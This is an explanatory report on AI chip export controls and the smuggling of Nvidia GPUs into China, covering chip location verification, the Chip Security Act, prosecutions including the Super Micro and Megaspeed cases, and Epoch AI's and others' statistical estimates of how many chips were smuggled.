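Exporters check customers earlier, before shipping the chips. They already collect company names, addresses and financial statements. Enhanced checks would add a search of corporate filings for hidden owners, which commercial software can do automatically. This search could well have flagged New Matrix, the approved company with the vacant office, because Chinese company records showed its owner's link to a blacklisted fund. The checks would not stop a buyer who looks honest and decides to resell the chips a year later.

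Audits of rented computing power have become more relevant since BIS restricted data centres that serve Chinese companies. Before that rule, Avellar and Grunewald proposed that cloud providers calculate how much computing each customer did over a period by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time in use and the share of capacity used. The November 2026 rule instead limits how much computing power is available at any one time, so auditors would mainly need records of which chips the provider had assigned to each customer.

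### Locating chips by signal delay

A server at a known place can check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. The server sends an unpredictable message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, so no other chip can produce that reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of the server.

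Replies take longer than the physical minimum because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. The server has to accept some delay, or it would reject chips that are where they should be. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of accepted delay lets a smuggler with a fast private line keep a chip about 100 kilometres farther away by cable.

The method should work much better in Singapore and Malaysia than in northern Vietnam, because they are farther from China. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen could pass for one in Singapore only if the server allowed about 26 milliseconds of slack. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so 1.5 milliseconds might be enough there.

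Rajaraman and colleagues propose to shrink the allowance by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the reply never passes through the owner's computers. In their simulations, the variation in honest replies fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system detected every attempt to relay the signal from 300 kilometres away. However, the simulated cell had no other traffic. The design also requires new hardware, so it would not work for chips already in use.

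The simpler version needs only a software update. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has said it is developing the technology, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. A network of timing servers would cost up to $12.5 million a year by Avellar and Grunewald's estimate, less than a tenth of the cost of the new agents BIS wants. The network would supplement those agents, who would still have to investigate when a chip stops responding. It also can't locate chips that haven't been switched on, so smugglers can divert them while they are still in crates.

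Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The software is voluntary, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the data-centre operator who installs it can disable or remove it. It could help an honest operator notice theft, but a smuggler would not install it. Unless every buyer has to run the software, its absence is not evidence of smuggling.

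### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these methods. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. AIAIAI.FYI listed it as one of the three chip bills in the defence package, which was still awaiting final votes on 9 December.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to tell whether they have been diverted. If Trump signs the package in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027.

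The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work support his account.

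Feasibility may matter less than it seems, because the bill does not require electronic tracking. Commerce can choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and the alleged deception in the Super Micro case illustrates it. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version.

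Commerce could therefore comply with the act by requiring timed signals from every new chip or by sending auditors on a date everyone knows. Either requirement would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after it takes effect. Chips already in foreign data centres or in China would not be covered unless their owners resold them.

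## Criminal cases and investigations of chip smuggling

At least two people have admitted in American courts to helping smuggle Nvidia chips to China, and prosecutors have charged others with smuggling on a much larger scale. In the biggest case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China. The cases leave little doubt that organised smuggling took place in 2024 and 2025, but they are poor evidence of its total scale or of whether it grew after January 2025.

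### Where chips leave the legal trade

A server with Nvidia chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, and someone can lie about the buyer at each sale.

Some diversion starts inside the United States. A buyer claims the chips are for an American customer, who needs no export licence, and then ships them abroad under a false description. In other cases, a company in Southeast Asia orders the servers, claims to be the end user and forwards them to China. Until November 2026, most companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand needed no licence, so the seller's checks were the main obstacle. A genuine data centre operator can also install some of the chips it buys and resell the rest, which is harder to detect because its business is real.

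Sellers' checks sometimes stop smuggling attempts. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people whom federal authorities accused in March 2026 of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In October 2023, one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, and the group claimed the users were in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

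People keep trying to smuggle chips because of the profits. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Nvidia calls diversion "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support probably makes a smuggled server less useful, but in October 2026 buyers in mainland China were still willing to pay about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server.

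### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the authorities called a "fixer". According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the three used a pass-through company to hide their Chinese customers and falsified documents to conceal where the servers were going. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers contained H200s and B200s.

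According to Converge Digest, the $2.5 billion in the case is the value of the servers bought in 2024 and 2025, while the $510 million covers American-assembled systems that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The conspiracy charge covers the larger sum, but prosecutors can prove a conspiracy without showing that every server reached China. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, $510 million would buy roughly 13,000 to 20,000 chips, or fewer if that sum includes the rest of the server.

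The AI Diffusion Rule may help explain why so much equipment was shipped in a few weeks. The rule's licence requirement for Southeast Asia was due to start on 15 May 2025, so anyone shipping through the region had a reason to hurry. If smugglers were trying to beat the deadline, those weeks are a poor basis for estimating how much they ship in an ordinary month.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove the charges against Liaw.

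Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in March that it had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Liaw has left the board.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, a Chinese citizen named Shuwei Shao. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies as a front to order servers for the Singapore company Megaspeed and for customers in China. The US attorney said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

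If prosecutors can prove this, it will support critics of the H200 policy, who doubt that a Chinese buyer's assurances can keep chips away from the armed forces. But Shao and Chang are fugitives, and the United States may never be able to try them.

### The Texas and California cases

The Justice Department announced another large case in December 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. As The Wire China points out, many of the smuggled chips were H200s. They would still have needed a licence under the new policy, so a buyer who wanted to avoid questions about its customers would have had a reason to smuggle.

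The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, centred on Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global. Both had pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the money came from China.

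The $160 million includes attempted exports. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips, less than a third of that total, reached China, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The government seized just over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. They also allege that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, helped to arrange inspections of the mislabelled chips and discussed false explanations to give the authorities.

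The California case is larger but at an earlier stage. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official also alleged that Lui had sold the equipment to the Chinese government.

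Gerut also describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say a fake property company helped send 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

| Case | Amount in the alleged scheme | Amount that prosecutors say reached China | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
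| Super Micro, New York | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Lui, California | More than $300 million | More than $300 million | Alleged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million | About $50 million | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Failed orders through Thailand | $170 million for the first order | None from the two orders | Alleged |
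| Property company, Florida | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and ten supercomputers | 400 A100s | Alleged |

*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips. Sentences that short may not deter people who expect to make millions on an order. But Hsu faced up to ten years, and one sentence is too little evidence to judge how harshly courts will punish chip smuggling.

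### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the most important company under investigation because it bought so much Nvidia hardware. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that studies illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports of this hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and cites press reports that the company was the largest importer in the region. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly totalled $12 billion, but that figure may include orders that Nvidia never delivered or equipment missing from the import records.

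One reason for suspicion is that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs, but its catalogued stock is only about 86,000. The import count looks plausible, since $4.6 billion for 136,000 GPUs is about $34,000 each, a reasonable price for an H100 or something newer. At that price, the 50,000 missing GPUs would be worth about $1.7 billion. They would equal 50,000 H100-equivalents if all were H100s, or about 114,000 if all were B200s. The upper figure is close to the most that China could have received in licensed H200s by October 2026.

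The gap does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Some of the GPUs may have been in storage or in another company's building during the count, and Megaspeed could have lawfully resold some outside China. It could dispel much of the suspicion by showing where they are, but according to Huang, it seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of its equipment.

Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed has an ultimate parent in China, it needed licences for advanced chips from November 2023 onward, and some of its purchases may have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

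The location of the chips affects US control over them more than it affects how much computing power China has. The United States can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia and ask who its customers are, but it has little hope of recovering a chip from Shenzhen. Chinese companies could rent GPUs from Megaspeed without a licence before November 2026, so the 86,000 catalogued GPUs may have helped Chinese AI developers more than the missing 50,000 did.

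On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with six affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not claim that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

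The listing has little effect on Megaspeed's access to advanced chips, because Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier and BIS had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to all three countries four days before the announcement. Megaspeed also keeps the chips it already has. The listing does restrict lesser goods that a data centre needs, such as spare parts and weaker chips. But while the affiliates rule is suspended, the listing would not automatically cover a new subsidiary, so BIS would have to notice it and add it by name.

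The date of the listing is better evidence about American policy than its effect is. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. Until the trade truce, BIS had been adding Chinese entities every few months, often dozens at a time. The gap of about 13 months is independent evidence for Bessent's claim that Commerce was holding back.

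The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The indictment of 8 December appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Oreskovic also cites a New York Times report, based on American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Such contact would not show where the missing GPUs went.

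### Jensen Huang's testimony

BIS published its decision on Megaspeed hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Huang had resigned less than two weeks earlier after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive, to whom he says he gave no confidential information.

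Huang defended Nvidia's conduct before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with any government inquiry. He admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

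*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties were hostile to Huang. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China, and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it".

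Huang argued that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". The latest indictment describes a very similar chain, in which a server maker bought Nvidia's chips, Shao's companies allegedly ordered the servers as a front for Megaspeed, and Megaspeed had customers in China.

This defence is much weaker for the equipment that Megaspeed bought under its own name. Nvidia knew the company as one of its biggest customers and had inspected its data centres. Nvidia later cut Megaspeed off, but Faisal found that its directory still listed the company as an official cloud partner in late November 2026. Nvidia may just have forgotten to update the page, but other suppliers who checked it would have seen an endorsement of a customer that Nvidia no longer trusted.

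Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the smuggling. After the December indictment, Nvidia said it was cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*).

### Evidence from Chinese purchases and trade data

C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without credentials to sell them. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

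These records often identify the final user, which American court cases often do not. They are weaker evidence of how the chips reached that user. A restricted chip on sale in China in 2025 may have arrived that year, but an older model such as the A100 could have entered before the controls began and passed through several owners since.

C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in Southeast Asian trade data. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

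Together the purchases and shipments come to about $15 million, a twentieth of the sum in the Lui case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it reviewed only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Its data would miss GPUs described as ordinary computer parts, as prosecutors allege happened in the Texas case. The study is useful mainly because it found the same trade in records that don't depend on informants or prosecutors' claims.

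### Why the cases do not give a total

Criminal cases can establish that smuggling happened, which chips were involved and how the smugglers avoided detection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Justice Department records describe legitimate-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. These methods recur across separate investigations, so they are probably not limited to one group.

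The New York, California and Texas schemes together delivered at least $860 million worth of equipment to China, if prosecutors are right about the amounts and the cases do not overlap. That is about a quarter of the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed H200 sales to China by late October 2026. Most of the $860 million depends on charges that prosecutors have yet to prove at trial.

The total is much harder to estimate than this minimum. The headline sums can't be added together because they mix deliveries with failed orders and may count the same servers twice. For example, the servers that Shao allegedly ordered for Megaspeed could be counted in both the $2.5 billion of the Super Micro case and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports.

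The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. American investigators can most easily obtain evidence when the goods, the money or the suspects pass through the United States, as they did in all three of the largest cases. If a factory in Taiwan builds a server and a reseller in Singapore sends it to Shenzhen, American law may still apply, but investigators may have no warehouse to search or suspect to arrest in the United States. Nobody knows whether such routes carry more or fewer chips than those in the indictments.

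The dates make it hard to detect a trend. Prosecutors say that the exports in the Texas case and the A100 shipments in the Florida case began in October 2024, that the Super Micro scheme began around 2024, and that the group that tried to order through Thailand started work in 2023. The known activity took place both before and after January 2025, and nearly all the dated shipments took place before the end of 2025. Conditions were different in 2026, when H200s were available under American licence but Beijing was restricting imports. Most cases about smuggling in 2026 have probably not reached the courts yet.

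## Statistical estimates of how many chips were smuggled

In the most detailed estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI calculated that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI sees a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Even the bottom of that range is more than the 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s that Chinese companies bought legally. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is ever discovered.

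### Adding up the known cases

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore makes two estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving the legal trade and one based on sales to buyers in China, and combines them.

The first estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding smuggling attempts known to have failed. Epoch AI lists 12 cases, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000) make up almost 90 per cent of that computing power. Epoch AI counts a B200 as roughly 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.27 that follows from Lenovo's specifications.

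Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing GPUs. It then reduces the total by about a fifth, because reports are sometimes wrong. Finally, it scales the result up to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

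Epoch AI does this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the totals vary. The median from this side is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing that by a fifth leaves 153,000. If those chips are a quarter of everything smuggled, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000.

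| Assumed detection rate | If Megaspeed diverted none of the missing GPUs | If it diverted half | If it diverted all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

This table simplifies Epoch AI's estimate by using single values instead of ranges, but its middle column comes close to Epoch AI's median and interval. Lowering the detection rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the estimated total by eight. The uncertainty about Megaspeed has a smaller effect, but at a detection rate of 25 per cent it still changes the total by about 360,000 H100-equivalents, more than all 12 known cases combined.

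Epoch AI's central value for the detection rate is about 25 per cent. Its report gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. Epoch AI based the central value partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also expects authorities to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals.

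The comparison is reasonable but still a guess. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they normally miss, but nobody has tested the 25 per cent figure for chips that way.

A single detection rate may also be wrong for cases of such different sizes. Applying 25 per cent to Megaspeed implies that about three operations of its size remain hidden for every one in the news, which is hard to believe when such companies buy tens of thousands of chips from one manufacturer. If 80 per cent of the chips in the category of the two giant cases are detected, but only 10 per cent of those in smaller cases, the simplified total falls from 610,000 to about 400,000, and most of it comes from small smugglers.

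Epoch AI may also have counted some GPUs twice. In April 2026, it believed that Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Super Micro case were separate buyers with different suppliers, but prosecutors alleged in the 8 December indictment that Shao ordered servers for Megaspeed. The correction for undetected smuggling would have made any double counting larger.

### Counting sellers inside China

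The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so many sellers advertise openly, and reporters can find them.

Much of the method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers online and was in direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, about half to twice the Journal's count. They assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average.

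The midpoints of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller, or roughly 118,000 chips. To account for chips that buyers import without using these sellers, Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, which would raise the total to about 144,000.

The number of chips sold per seller is the weakest input in the estimate. Grunewald and Fist's average from news reports was only about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips. They chose higher numbers because a few reported deals were much larger, including single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers described monthly orders in the hundreds. A few big sellers can account for most of a market, but the estimate then depends on how many big sellers there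 were.

Other evidence supports the higher numbers. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited interviews by The Information with people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Those deals would total at least $800 million, or about 16,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price one Chinese buyer paid. The eight networks alone would have sold more chips than 75 sellers who each sold the reported average.

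Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a card listing, which would imply about 100,000 GPUs in all. But some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, so this total is poor evidence of the market's size, though the search is good evidence that a market existed.

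The best-known figure for 2025 comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months after the United States restricted the H20. The article, which Ars Technica republished as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, describes B200s, H200s and H100s sold openly on social media in packaging from Supermicro, Dell and Asus. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was no shortage. The three companies said they strictly followed export rules, and the newspaper did not suggest that they knew about the sales.

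Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for $400 million of it. Epoch AI therefore allowed for individual sellers moving chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year during those months.

The seller-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the case-side estimate of 530,000 by averaging random draws from the two, giving more weight to the case-side draws. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the seller-side estimate because both distributions include a few very high values that pull the averages up.

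Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two sets of evidence are independent. Several deals appear in both sets, and both rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The CNAS study covers 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, covers 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions, which put the CNAS median at 136,000 chips, though Grunewald and Fist round it to 140,000.

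| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch AI took its range for sales per seller, and its 2024 range for the number of sellers, from CNAS. ChinaTalk based its simulation on the CNAS model, and its cumulative total of 452,000 chips is the sum of the CNAS median for 2024, 140,000, and its own median for 2025. It counted all 140,000 as H100s, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s. Correcting for that would lower the total to about 415,000.

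ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also rely on the Super Micro allegations. Before prosecutors announced those charges, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000. ChinaTalk then raised its lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 per cent. Another indictment could change the estimate by as much.

The same caution applies to figures for China's total computing power. On 30 April, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its data on who owns AI chips (*Changelog*, 2026). Anyone who uses those data to check the smuggling estimate is partly comparing it with itself.

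The CNAS researchers' forecast shows how hard smuggling is to predict. In October 2023 they estimated a 50 per cent chance that smugglers would take more than 12,500 chips to China in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times that number.

### Objections and a check from customs data

Nvidia long denied publicly that the smuggling existed. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed some reports as "tall tales". In December 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate that smugglers were getting Nvidia-based computers into China, but his concession did not settle how many chips were smuggled.

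Nvidia's point that it does not service smuggled systems is more relevant to the estimates. ChinaTalk accepts that the lack of servicing makes it unclear how much of the smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters, and its estimate does not subtract worn-out chips. Breakdowns alone would probably not change the total much. Even if smuggled chips failed ten times as often as chips in the fleet that Avellar and Grunewald describe, China would lose less than 5 per cent of them a year.

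Grunewald and Fist criticise their own method more directly. They looked for ways large-scale smuggling could succeed rather than ways it could fail, so they expect that they underestimated the difficulties, which suggests their estimate is too high. On the other hand, they gave only about a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were also using real cloud companies as fronts in 2024, and American officials later suspected Megaspeed of doing roughly that.

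Customs records provide a check without assuming a detection rate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have good reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia and much less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China.

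At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. That is a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, and all of them would have passed through one country. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. The two customs services may classify servers differently or record different countries for goods that pass through Hong Kong, and some of the servers may contain no restricted chips. But Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's April study, used data that did not come from prosecutors or interviews with smugglers, and the result makes a true total of only a few tens of thousands of chips less plausible.

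### Why the estimates rose from 2024 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of chips smuggled into China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from better chips, so the tripling does not by itself show that enforcement collapsed after January 2025. The average smuggled chip had 0.94 times the computing power of an H100 in 2024 and 1.71 times in 2025, when about half of smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

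Nvidia did not ship Blackwell chips in large numbers until 2025. After that, a smuggler who moved the same number of crates as before could deliver much more computing power without getting better at avoiding detection. Demand was also growing quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for computing grows by a factor of 2.3 to 4 each year, so smuggling might have tripled even if enforcement had stayed the same.

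The tighter rule on the H20 also encouraged smuggling. Before April 2025 China was buying about 44,000 H100-equivalents of H20s per quarter, and losing that supply gave buyers a stronger reason to pay for smuggled chips. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of chips were smuggled into China in the following three months. Those chips also come to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so the known smuggling alone roughly replaced the lost processing power. But it replaced only about an eighth of the lost memory bandwidth, and Chinese companies had bought the H20 mainly for its fast memory.

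None of the three models measures enforcement. Epoch AI's central assumption for the number of sellers falls from about 75 in 2024 to about 63 in 2025. Better chips, growing demand and the H20 restriction are enough to explain the estimated rise in smuggling, so the rise is weak evidence that enforcement became looser. It is better evidence that the controls did not stop large amounts of computing power from entering China in 2025.

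Comparing whole years also exaggerates the change since the January 2025 baseline, because smuggling was probably already growing during 2024. Epoch AI assigns about a third of the 2024 total, or 52,000 H100-equivalents, to the last quarter. The average for 2025 was 120,000 per quarter, 2.3 times as many. But Epoch AI divided the 2024 total among quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production, so the figure for the last quarter is an assumption.

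### Smuggling in 2026

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates stop at the end of 2025. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) wrote in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power. That figure covers the total accumulated so far, so it does not show how many chips smugglers moved in 2026.

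The trade continued. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country. At $31,000 each, $12.2 million would buy about 390 chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, an analysis from November 2026, found several Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. If their claims are true, some chips smuggled into China and Hong Kong do not stay there.

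Epoch AI did not predict whether smuggling would rise or fall after 2025. It noted that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling, and that the looser American rules had an uncertain effect on legal shipments. Legal shipments stayed small for most of 2026, largely because Beijing restricted imports.

Prices suggest that smuggled chips became scarcer relative to demand. Grunewald and Fist report that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's cases include larger markups, of about 28 per cent in one deal and 106 per cent in another. By the end of October 2026, the price of an H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year. Memory had become more expensive, but if smugglers could still have met Chinese companies' demand for servers, competition among sellers should have kept the price closer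 to what buyers paid elsewhere.

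## Chip production inside China and the controls on chipmaking equipment

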